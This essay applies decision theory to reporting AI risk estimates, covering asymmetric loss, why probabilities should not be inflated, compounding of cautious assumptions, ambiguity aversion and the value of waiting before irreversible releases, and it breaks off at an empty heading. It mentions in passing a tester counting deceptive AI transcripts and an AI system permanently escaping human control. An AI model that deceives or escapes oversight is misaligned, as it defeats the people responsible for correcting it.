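Whether a reported estimate should lean toward danger depends largely on what is being estimated. A model either can or can't help an amateur make a weapon, so the estimate can be a probability that it can. But the date when such a model will arrive, or the number of people an attack would injure, could take many values. A manager who wants one number for these is asking for a single value from a range, and the best choice often leans toward danger. The same reasoning does not hold for probabilities, although people often apply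 it to them.

### Picking one number from a range

Suppose a health ministry asks an analyst how many people would need an antidote after a chemical attack, and will stockpile exactly the number she gives. Her uncertainty follows a bell curve with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 3,000. Each missing dose does nine times as much harm as each unused one.

She can start from a low number and ask whether to add one more dose. The dose prevents 9 units of loss if someone turns out to need it and adds 1 if nobody does, so it is worth adding if the chance that someone will need it is above 10 percent. She should therefore stop at the number that the true need has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding, which is the 90th percentile of her distribution, or about 13,800 doses.

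In general, let u be the loss for each unit of underestimation and o the loss for each unit of overestimation. If q is the probability that the true value lies below the report, raising the report stops being worthwhile when u(1 − q) = oq, so

q = u/(u + o).

*Optimal Prediction under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) derives this result, which holds for a distribution of any shape. It is equivalent to the analyst applying the threshold formula to each dose separately, with a threshold probability of 1/(1 + 9).

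For dates, leaning toward danger usually means reporting an earlier one. If an analyst expects a hazardous capability in 24 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months, and each month of unreadiness is nine times as bad as each month of needless readiness, she should report the 10th percentile, which is about 16 months.

The cost ratio is hard to find. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, takes one from the Australian floods of February 2022. An insurance executive had said that 3 percent of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and planning and 97 percent to cleaning up, so Cressie suggests that forecasters might report the 97th percentile of a river's crest height. But the split describes total spending, and the formula requires the loss from each extra metre of error in either direction. A country that neglects prevention would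 have the same lopsided spending whatever those losses were.

### When large errors are disproportionately bad

Losses need not rise in a straight line. A small shortage of antidote may be a nuisance that neighbouring regions can cover, while a large one overwhelms the hospitals. Hal Varian introduced a loss function for such cases in 1975, in work on valuing real estate, and economists call it LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. If e is the true value minus the estimate, the loss is proportional to

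exp(ae) − ae − 1,

where a positive a makes underestimates worse. With a set at 0.5 and doses counted in thousands, falling 2,000 short is about twice as bad as having 2,000 too many, and falling 6,000 short is about eight times as bad as having 6,000 too many.

Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best estimate, (1/a) log E[exp(aY)], where Y is the unknown quantity and E the expected value. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this is

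μ + aσ²/2.

The analyst should report 12,250 doses, which is 2,250 above her mean. In *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, Zellner (1986) credits the result to Varian. He measures the error in the opposite direction, so the second term has a minus sign there.

The right margin depends on how uncertain the analyst is. If her standard deviation doubles, the margin doubles under the percentile rule and quadruples under LINEX. Christoffersen and Diebold show that a fixed margin, chosen to suit average conditions, can be worse than none when uncertainty is low. If better intelligence cut her standard deviation to 1,000 and she kept adding 2,250 doses, her expected loss would be nearly four times what it would be if she reported the mean. It is therefore better to calculate the margin from her current uncertainty than to add a fixed amount out of habit.

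Zellner was mainly interested in what an outsider can infer from lopsided forecasts, which economists had been treating as evidence of irrationality. Victor Zarnowitz had found that forecasters mostly underestimated inflation and overestimated real growth. Zellner pointed out that the errors alone can't show whether the cause was the unusual period, irrationality, or forecasters minimising a loss that was greater for errors in one direction. Similarly, an AI researcher whose predicted dates keep turning out too early may have misjudged the pace of progress, or she may have been reporting her 10th percentile.

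Readers could tell these cases apart if she said which number she was giving. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that when nobody specifies this, the ranking of forecasters can depend on the scoring rule. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05 and an "optimist" always forecast 5. The statistician had by far the lowest average squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute percentage error and the optimist had the lowest relative error. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either name the target, such as the mean or a particular percentile, or announce the scoring rule in advance.

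### Why a probability should not lean

The same formulas don't justify raising a probability. Suppose a quantity equals 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it isn't, with an 8 percent chance of 1. If underestimating is 9 times as bad as overestimating, the formula gives the 90th percentile, which is 0 because 92 percent of the probability is at 0. If underestimating is 19 times as bad, the formula gives the 95th percentile, which is 1. The answer switches from "don't prepare" to "prepare" when the threshold for preparing falls below 8 percent, and it is never an inflated probability such as 30 percent.

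With a equal to 3, LINEX does give a number in between: its best estimate of the same quantity is about 0.31. That figure would be useful to someone choosing how far to prepare, such as what fraction of a stockpile to fill, if their losses grow with the gap between preparation and need. It is still not the chance that the model is dangerous, and a manager who treats it as one and compares it with a 5 or 15 percent threshold will count the losses twice.

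Gneiting notes that the probability of an event is the mean of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who asks for a probability is therefore asking for a mean, so a percentile is the wrong answer. Under squared error, for example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 8 percent expects the best score by reporting 8 percent.

Analysts are often unsure of a risk's probability, and reporting the top of the range as a precaution can lead to choices that increase the expected harm. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) illustrates this with two chemicals. Chemical A gives cancer to 1 in 10,000 of the people exposed to it each year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that it gives cancer to 1 in 1,000. Judged by its upper bound, B looks ten times as dangerous as A. But a person's chance of getting cancer from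 B is 5 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the chance from A. A regulator who bans B, leaving people to use A instead, doubles the expected number of cancers.

One objection is that B could harm far more people at once. If a million people are exposed, A causes 100 cancers a year, while B has a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000. (Nichols and Zeckhauser print figures a tenth as large, but the comparison is the same.) They doubt that a thousand simultaneous deaths are worse than a thousand scattered ones, and add that even if they are, that would not justify inflating the probability.

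They recommend reporting the expected value. If scientists give a 90 percent chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the upper bound and almost twice the most likely figure. Reporting the average honestly can therefore seem alarmist to people who think only of the most likely case.

### When shading might help

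An estimator may still face a decision-maker who will misuse an honest number. Suppose a tester's evidence supports an 8 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Her manager should delay if the chance is above 5 percent, but he delays only if it is above 10 percent, and she can't change his rule. If she reports 16 percent, he will delay, which is the right decision.

This works only until the manager learns that she doubles her figures. Then he will halve them, and 16 percent becomes 8 again. If she reports 32 percent instead, he can divide by four. Worse, when she later believes a model really is 16 percent likely to be dangerous, she can't convince him of it. Her report may also reach an executive who would rightly cancel a model at 15 percent, and who could then cancel this one even though she puts its risk at only 8 percent.

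The case for shading is stronger when the estimator is reporting a quantity and the decision-maker can use only one number. Cressie observes that decision-makers often discard the stated uncertainty and treat the estimate as exact. Someone building a flood wall has to choose one height anyway, so a suitable percentile is the most useful figure to give. But the builder may add a safety margin to a figure that already includes one. In the earlier example, the analyst moved her date from 24 months to about 16. If a cautious manager takes off the same amount again, he will plan for about 8.6 months, and the capability has only a 0.5 percent chance of arriving by then. That plan would make sense if being late were about 190 times as bad as being early, but in the example it was only 9 times as bad. A colleague planning a product that needs the same capability may make a different mistake, reading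 "16 months" and promising customers something that will probably not exist by then. Labeling the figure "10th percentile" prevents both mistakes and keeps the shading from being misleading.

An estimator may exaggerate a danger when her audience is known to discount warnings. This works only if she knows the size of the discount and every reader applies the same one. Nichols and Zeckhauser also warn that exaggeration can create the discount. Policy makers who realise that assessors always exaggerate may discount their estimates and give more weight to affordability and short-term politics.

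The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 suggests that stronger warnings may still be ignored. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, had warned managers of a catastrophe six months earlier and argued for hours against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA management said it was aiming for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Given that thousandfold gap, doubling the engineers' estimate probably would not have changed anything.

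In all these cases the estimator can send two statements instead of one distorted number, "I think the chance is 8 percent" and "at the costs you have described, you should delay above 5 percent." If the manager rejects the second, he can argue about the costs without wondering whether the first is true.

### How cautious inputs compound

Shading can become extreme even when nobody intends it to. Analysts often calculate a risk by multiplying several uncertain factors, and they may choose a cautious value for each. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's simplest case, each of five independent factors is set at twice its expected value, and the product is 32 times the expected risk.

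The effect on percentiles is just as large. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) treats factors that follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms. Suppose there are five independent factors, each with a standard deviation of s on the logarithmic scale. Setting each at its 95th percentile raises its logarithm by 1.645s and the total by 8.22s. But the standard deviation of the total is only √5 × s, or 2.24s, because independent errors partly cancel. The total is therefore 3.68 standard deviations above its median, which puts the product near its 99.99th percentile.

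| Number of equally uncertain factors | Percentile of the product when each factor is at its 95th | Percentile for each factor that puts the product at its 95th |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 99.0 | 88 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 83 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 77 |

If each factor's 95th percentile is five times its median, an analyst who multiplies all five 95th percentiles reports a risk 3,125 times the median. The product's 95th percentile is only about 37 times the median. Jamali (2015) finds the same problem in nuclear safety analysis, where reasonable caution can become extreme faster than expert analysts expect.

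Estimates of AI catastrophe can compound in this way when researchers break the path to disaster into steps. If five steps each have a 50 percent chance, given the ones before, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. A researcher who raises each step to 70 percent to be safe gets 17 percent, while one who lowers each to 40 percent, perhaps for fear of sounding hysterical, gets 1 percent. The adjustments to each step look modest, but the final estimates differ by a factor of about 16.

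### The dispute over cautious regulation

American regulators were making conservative assumptions of this kind when Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote. In assessing cancer risks, the Environmental Protection Agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. To estimate the greatest individual risk, it assumed that somebody spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It counted benign tumours in test animals along with malignant ones and used results from the most sensitive strain. For the dry-cleaning chemical perchloroethylene, other analysts tried two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. Regulators following standard procedure would have used the highest.

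Nichols and Zeckhauser's more serious complaint is that uneven exaggeration puts dangers in the wrong order. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as B, but assessors overstate A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators will control the less dangerous substance more strictly. Upper bounds exaggerate the least understood risks most, so they pull attention toward those risks.

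This nearly mattered when the agency tightened its limit on lead in petrol in 1985. Critics objected that refiners might replace the lead with more benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had estimated the harm from lead using studies of people exposed to close to everyday levels, and had left out possible effects on women and possible effects at lower doses. For benzene, it had extrapolated from workers who breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than the public did. Even so, the benzene estimate for service stations was under four cancers a year, and further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene overall. If the benzene estimate had been larger, the exaggeration could have blocked a valuable rule.

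EPA staff answered such complaints in a later paper, which is distinct from official policy according to its covering memo (EPA, 2004). They accept that percentiles compound when the inputs have the same spread and shape, but say that this is rare. Typically, they write, one factor, such as a chemical's concentration, varies a lot and the others vary little. A calculation supports this. If one lognormal factor ranges over three orders of magnitude and four others stay within about 25 percent of their usual values, setting all five at the 95th percentile puts the product only at about the 98th. They add that assessors usually combine high values for some inputs with average values for others. They also cite a 1994 National Research Council report, which found little evidence that the agency's estimates were markedly above the 95th or 99th percentiles that statisticians conventionally use.

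That is a good answer to the charge that the estimates are always absurd, but a weaker answer to the charge that they rank risks in the wrong order, because the amount of exaggeration still varies between assessments. The staff concede that without a detailed uncertainty analysis, nobody can tell where in the plausible range an estimate lies. Without that information, a decision-maker can't correct for the bias or compare two risks fairly.

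Regulators have also said that there isn't always an expected value to report. The National Academies' *Scientific Review of the Proposed Risk Assessment Bulletin* (2007) notes that the agency's 1986 cancer guidelines called central estimates of low-dose risk meaningless when they came from the curve that best fitted the observed data. Curves that fit the results at high doses can differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands at low ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser would have scientists assign a probability to each curve and take the weighted average. If scientists can't assign those probabilities, the argument for expected values loses its basis, but reporting the range, with the assumptions behind each end, is still more informative than reporting the upper end alone.

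### Must scientists weigh the costs of error?

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this problem since the 1950s. They call it inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

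Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might go to children or to monkeys. The evidence that it is safe is the same in both cases, but an error would be worse if the vaccine went to children, so no single decision to "accept" its safety could suit every use. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who announces a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

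Jeffrey seems right about the final number, but Heather Douglas found a problem at an earlier step. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she discussed studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists looking at the same liver slides disagreed about which contained tumours. Someone had to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and that meant risking either a false alarm or a missed cancer. In her 2009 book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, she argued that values may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough but may not serve as evidence themselves, so a scientist who wants stricter regulation can't treat that wish as a reason to believe that dioxins cause cancer.

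Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in his 2013 paper *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*. He argued that scientists can hedge until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a range or stating what follows from each assumption. Suppose a tester reads 200 transcripts of an AI model at work and finds 12 clear cases of deception and 20 borderline ones. She can report that the rate is 6 percent without the borderline cases and 16 percent with them, so she needn't decide how to count them.

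Hedging works well for one such choice, but an evaluation may involve dozens, and ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 combinations. Nobody can report them all, and a range wide enough to cover them may be useless. So Douglas is right that some judgments about error will remain inside the estimate. But this is a weak reason to lean each judgment toward danger, because the leanings compound just as cautious inputs do. The tester would do better to choose the most plausible option at each step, disclose the few choices that change the result most, and let whoever makes the decision weigh how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

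### Publishing a probability of AI catastrophe

Price applies Douglas's view to AI. He quotes her argument that society should hold scientists, like everyone else, responsible for considering the consequences of their errors. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price uses the slogan "big bang, low bar" to say that a huge possible loss lowers the threshold for taking a risk seriously. He therefore criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms.

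Price makes a strong argument about when to set a danger aside. He offers commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The comparison is loose, since AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Still, if a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, her estimate is 10,000 times that bound. Her honest estimate is enough to show that the danger deserves attention, and raising it to 5 percent would add nothing to Price's case.

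The argument also doesn't show that low estimates are likely to be mistaken. Price recommends scepticism toward overly dismissive experts and asks whether they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. That is a fair question to ask someone who says the risk can be ignored, but researchers at both ends of the dispute need to allow for their own errors.

Publication makes the problems with shading worse, because the researcher can't know who will use her number. Legislators, investors and other researchers have different thresholds, and other researchers may also take her figure as evidence. Suppose ten of them each believe the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent, but four publish 10 percent as a precaution. The published average is 5.8 percent. A colleague who trusts that average will raise her own credence, although nobody has discovered anything. If she also adds a precaution, the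 next average will be higher still. Researchers who fear needless panic could push the average down in the same way.

A good published figure needs a plain description of the event, a time limit, and a statement of what precautions it assumes. It should be the author's credence, reported with its range and the most influential assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly applies caution to the research process. It discusses a 2021 essay in which Alex Flint argued that prudence requires precaution about AI, and proposes duties for researchers that include transparency, adversarial testing and audits of their own uncertainty. A researcher can fulfil all three without raising or lowering her estimate.

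Rudner's argument applies in full when a company publishes a verdict instead of a number. A company that declares a model safe to release accepts a hypothesis on behalf of everyone who will rely on it. Wrongly declaring the model safe could do far more harm than a needless delay, so the company should require strong evidence first. If its testers still see an 8 percent chance of danger and the threshold for delay is 5 percent, the company should publish the 8 percent estimate and not declare the model safe.

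## Unknown probabilities and mistakes that cannot be undone

A tester who can put the chance of danger at 8 percent has an easier task than many people who study AI. For the gravest harms, one careful analyst may estimate the chance at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, and neither may be able to show that the other is wrong. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning that the evidence does not establish a single probability. Decision-makers may be tempted to act on the 20 percent figure to be safe.

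For a single decision, expected utility theory gives no reason to do that. Only the average probability matters, as with Nichols and Zeckhauser's two chemicals. Suppose a company finds the two figures equally credible, which makes the average 10.5 percent, and a dangerous model would do $200 million of harm. The expected harm is then $21 million. If cancelling the model would avert all of the harm but cost $30 million, the company should go ahead. If it acted on the higher figure, it would expect $40 million of harm and cancel.

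To get 10.5 percent, the company had to judge how credible each analyst was. Some theorists think people often have no basis for such judgments.

### Acting on the worst case

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, published in a journal in 1989) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B also holds 100 black and red balls, but in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 if she correctly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on black should think that less than half of urn B is black. If she also prefers urn A when betting on red, she should think that less than half of urn B is red, and both can't be true.

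Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that she knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so she considers a whole set of them. She values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the set, then picks the bet she values most. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. If urn B could hold any mixture, the lowest expected value of a bet on black from it is $0, while the same bet on urn A has an expected value of $50. A company that applied the rule to its model would cancel it, because release has a worst expected loss of $40 million and cancelling has a certain loss of $30 million.

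The rule has some intuitive support. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it from several assumptions about preferences, and the assumption that makes it cautious is that people like to hedge. For example, someone betting on urn B can toss a coin to choose her colour, which gives her exactly a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the urn contains. It seems reasonable for her to value that guarantee.

*Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) reviews other rules that economists have since proposed. In the smooth ambiguity model (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005), a person weighs every probability by its credibility but gives extra weight to those with bad results. For instance, the company could square the expected loss under each analyst's figure before averaging. The squares of 2 and 40 average 802, which is the square of about 28.3. The company would then treat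 the release as a loss of $28.3 million, as if the chance of danger were about 14 percent. It would be more cautious than an expected-utility maximiser, but it still wouldn't cancel.

In both models the pessimism is in the decision rule, not in the person's beliefs. Someone who believed that urn B was mostly red would gladly bet on red. A person who follows maxmin values a bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and a bet on red as if it held no red ones, and she can't believe both. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* shows that the same set of probabilities can also support a different rule, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the set. The set represents a person's beliefs whichever rule she uses, so a company whose estimates of a risk run from 1 to 20 percent should report that whole range even if it uses maxmin to decide.

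Maxmin does not always favour the precaution, either. Suppose withholding the model could leave hospitals open to a cyberattack that would also cost $200 million, and the chance of such an attack could be as high as 30 percent. The worst expected loss is then at least $60 million from withholding and $40 million from release, so maxmin favours release.

### Plans that fall apart

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of a paper published the next year, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that ambiguity-averse choices stop looking sensible once a person has to make several in a row. Their main example is an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions.

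Suppose a player will be told whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins $10. If not, she bets on black or red for the same prize. Before the draw, a maxmin player plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, while "black or yellow" might win with a probability of only 1/3. Then she hears that the ball is not yellow. The chance of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. Black has the better worst case, so she switches to black.

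This change of mind can lose her money. Suppose she could have committed to black in advance for free, but paid $1 to keep the choice open because she meant to bet on red. She then bets on black anyway, so whatever colour the ball is, she is $1 poorer than if she had committed.

A player who foresees the switch can protect herself by refusing to hear whether the ball is yellow, and may even pay not to hear. Or she can force herself to follow her original plan, but then her choices depend on money she can't get back. Suppose the prize for yellow is now optional. If it costs $3, she buys it and plans to bet on red. If it costs $4, she doesn't buy it and plans to bet on black. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the purchase makes no difference to the remaining bet, but she still bets on red if she bought the prize and on black if she didn't.

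Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person would be embarrassed by any of this. They suspect that people in Ellsberg's experiment are misapplying a habit that serves them well when somebody else might rig the odds. That explanation leaves some room for worst-case reasoning about AI. An attacker who looks for a model's weakest safeguard makes the worst case more likely, and a company should include that in its estimate. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an unknown technical fact, such as whether a model has a certain ability, because nobody is changing it to thwart the company.

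A reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, objects that many of these arguments don't apply to newer models of ambiguity. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein acknowledge that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. So nobody has proved that the company must give the two analysts equal weight. But maxmin has a serious defect as a rule for AI companies, because it can give them a reason to avoid test results. Maxmin also changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the average and the worst figure. At a threshold of 5 percent, the company should act whichever figure it uses.

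### Learning by taking the risk

The gap between 1 and 20 percent does matter when the same choice will come up again, because experience can show which figure is closer. *Rationally Biased Learning* (De Lara, 2017) extends Haselton and Nettle's snake example to a traveller who doesn't know how common snakes are. On every trip she either crosses the grass and finds out whether a snake was there, or takes a long detour and learns nothing about the snakes. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and wants the best total result over all her trips, with later trips counting for less.

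Suppose a detour means a loss of 1, a bite means a loss of 10 and a safe crossing means no loss. The traveller should then take the detour if the probability of a bite is above 10 percent. She thinks this probability is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent. For a single trip she should take the detour, since crossing has an expected loss of 1.05. Now suppose she has 20 trips ahead of her and gives them equal weight.

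| Policy for 20 trips | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cross every time, whatever happens | 21 |
| Take the detour every time | 20 |
| Cross until the first bite, then take the detour | 14.3 |

She should start by crossing, even though her estimate of the danger is above the threshold. If snakes are rare, she will probably save herself many detours. If they are common, she will soon find out and stop.

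De Lara works out the best policy using the Gittins index. For any state of belief, the index is the guaranteed payoff per trip that the traveller would find just as attractive as being free to keep crossing for as long as she likes. She crosses while the index is above the payoff of the detour. A safe crossing never lowers the index, so she can stop only after a bite. Once she stops, she gets no new evidence, so she never has a reason to start again. A traveller who is pessimistic enough at the outset never crosses.

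The index is at least as high as the expected payoff of one crossing, because crossing also brings information. The traveller therefore gives up only when her estimate is at or above the 10 percent threshold. If snakes are rarer than that, she is overestimating them and will never find out. De Lara offers this as a rational basis for the human tendency to overestimate rare dangers.

The result doesn't show that it is rational to believe something worse than the evidence supports. Imagine 1,000 travellers whose grass has a 1 percent chance of a snake and 1,000 whose grass has a 20 percent chance. On the first crossing, snakes bite about 10 travellers in the first group and 200 in the second. All 210 have the same evidence, so they all raise their estimate to about 19 percent and stop crossing. The 10 are much too pessimistic and will stay that way. But the 210 face an average risk of about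 19 percent, so their estimate is right given what they know. By McKay and Efferson's definition, they have no cognitive bias. Someone who studied only the safer grass would wrongly conclude that the 10 were biased.

De Lara suggests that the countries that gave up nuclear energy after the 2011 accident in Japan may have followed this pattern. The comparison is imperfect, because a country that closes its reactors can still learn from countries that keep theirs running. Companies can also learn by watching each other's AI models.

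### When the first harm is the last

The case for crossing early depends on De Lara's assumption that a bite is "painful though not lethal". Crossing every time is worse than never crossing, so the third policy's whole advantage comes from the traveller's ability to stop after a bite. If the first bite killed her, she could never do so. A safe crossing would still lower her estimate, from 10.5 to about 9.5 percent. But she could allow for that lower estimate before her first trip, since she would be alive to make later decisions only if every crossing had been safe, so the prospect of learning would give her no additional reason to cross.

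For the same reason, society can learn from AI-assisted fraud by letting some of it happen and fixing the weaknesses it exposes, but it can't learn that way from an AI system that permanently escapes human control. Smaller failures might give a warning first, and people could learn from the ones they survive.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) models this difference over two periods. Regulators find out whether AI is harmful only by letting people use it, and wider use makes them more likely to detect a real harm. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, the harm, if it is real, is 10 per period, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI if it thinks the harm is less than 10 percent likely to be real.

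If society can learn from use and then withdraw the technology, it should adopt AI fully at any credence up to about 17 percent. (Gans's printed formula gives 21 percent, but it has a minus sign where his algebra requires a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, society should adopt AI fully only up to about 5.5 percent, and only in part between 5.5 and 10 percent. Being able to undo the decision therefore roughly triples the highest credence at which full adoption is justified.

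### Why an irreversible step should wait

Economists studied irreversible decisions long before they studied AI. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that delaying such a decision can be best even when delay is costly, as did separate work by Claude Henry the same year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to clear-cut logging. The authorities can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but they can't undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to reflect the options it closes off. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

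A company faces a similar choice when it considers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Once other people have copied the weights, the company can't recall them. Suppose publishing brings $30 million of benefits in each of two years, but there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either year leads to $400 million of harm in the second year. By the end of the first year, tests will show for certain whether it is dangerous.

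| Choice | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $60 million | −$340 million | $20 million |
| Wait a year, then publish if safe | $30 million | 0 | $27 million |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the company considers only publishing now or never, it should publish, because its estimate of the chance of danger is below the 15 percent threshold for holding back. But waiting is better than either, since publishing now is the best choice only if the chance of danger is below about 8 percent. The option to wait therefore makes the company more cautious without raising its estimate. If it could take the weights back after the first year, it could publish now, collect that year's benefits and withdraw a dangerous model before it did any harm. That would be worth $57 million, and the company would have no reason to wait.

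The company in this example is not averse to risk, since it picks the option with the highest expected value. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, confirm that the effect is separate from risk aversion. Earlier economists had found cases, when people choose how much to invest and not just whether to invest, in which the prospect of learning more justifies a larger irreversible commitment now. Narain and colleagues accept that two such cases are real, but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. The effect is well established for a yes-or-no choice such as whether to publish weights, but less general for a question such as how fast to expand.

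### What waiting has to achieve

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on including this effect in cost-benefit analysis, states that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. If the company in the example learned nothing during the year, it could then either publish, with an expected loss of $10 million, or never publish. Waiting would be worth zero at best, so the company should publish now for the expected $20 million.

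Imperfect tests fall between these extremes. Suppose the tests never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a dangerous model. Waiting is then better than publishing now only if the tests catch at least 81 percent of dangerous models. Someone who calls for a delay on these grounds should therefore be able to say what people will learn in the meantime, and how reliably.

Economists who study AI disagree about where that information will come from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks as time passes, and concludes that the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Gans points out that this result depends on society learning about the risks without adopting the technology, as if researchers could discover every harm in a laboratory. Society seems to learn both before adoption and from it. Before release, testers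 can find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but they may not discover how millions of people will come to depend on the model until those people are using it.

Delay can also do permanent harm. If waiting a year cost the company another $10 million in users who never came back, whatever the tests found, then waiting would be worth $17 million and publishing now would be better. Sunstein makes the same point about climate change, where irreversibility may lie "on all sides". Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but a country also can't recover the money it spends on new power plants to avoid emitting them. An irreversible harm on one side therefore can't settle the question by itself. The decision-maker has to compare the irreversible losses from each choice, which for AI include whatever people lose while they wait for a useful system.

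The value of waiting may also be modest. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world.

Instead of waiting or committing to a full release, a company can sometimes release a model to a few users first. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that such a trial is valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. They recommend letting regulators require a trial and use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. Their example is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. A trial protects against harms that appear on a small scale and stop when the company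 withdraws access. It gives much less protection against harms that appear only after wide release, or that a single user could make permanent.

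## How unequal the costs of error are for AI

The calculations so far used assumed values for the losses from a miss and a false alarm. For the most serious AI dangers, people disagree about those losses at least as much as they disagree about the probabilities.

Price, a philosopher, would like his slogan "big bang, low bar" to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people can hold editors and politicians to it. As an argument for taking a particular precaution, his rule needs five premises:

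1. Missing the danger would be vastly worse than raising a false alarm.
2. The probability of the danger is not negligible.
3. The precaution is affordable.
4. The precaution works.
5. The precaution does not create a comparable danger.

All five were true of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Waiting for warmer weather would have protected the booster seals, done little harm and endangered nobody. If losing the shuttle and its crew was a thousand times worse than waiting, delay was justified once the risk of losing them exceeded about 0.1 percent. NASA's own engineers put the risk of an ordinary launch at about 1 percent. A NASA manager exaggerated the burden of waiting when he asked whether the engineers wanted him to launch "next April".

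With AI, people dispute every premise. To see how much each one matters, let C be the cost of the precaution, D the damage from the disaster, e the fraction of disasters that the precaution prevents, and n the chance that it causes an equally bad disaster of its own. The precaution is worth taking when peD > C + nD, or

p > (C/D + n)/e.

| Precaution | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| Costs a thousandth of the damage, always works, adds no danger | 0.1% |
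| Same, but costs ten times as much | 1% |
| Same as the first, but prevents only one disaster in ten | 1% |
| Same as the first, but has a 0.5% chance of causing an equal disaster | 0.6% |
| Has all three faults | 15% |

Someone with a credence of 5 percent should take any of the first four precautions but not the last. A critic can therefore accept that the danger is real and enormous but still reject a precaution because it has several moderate faults.

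### What a low bar justifies

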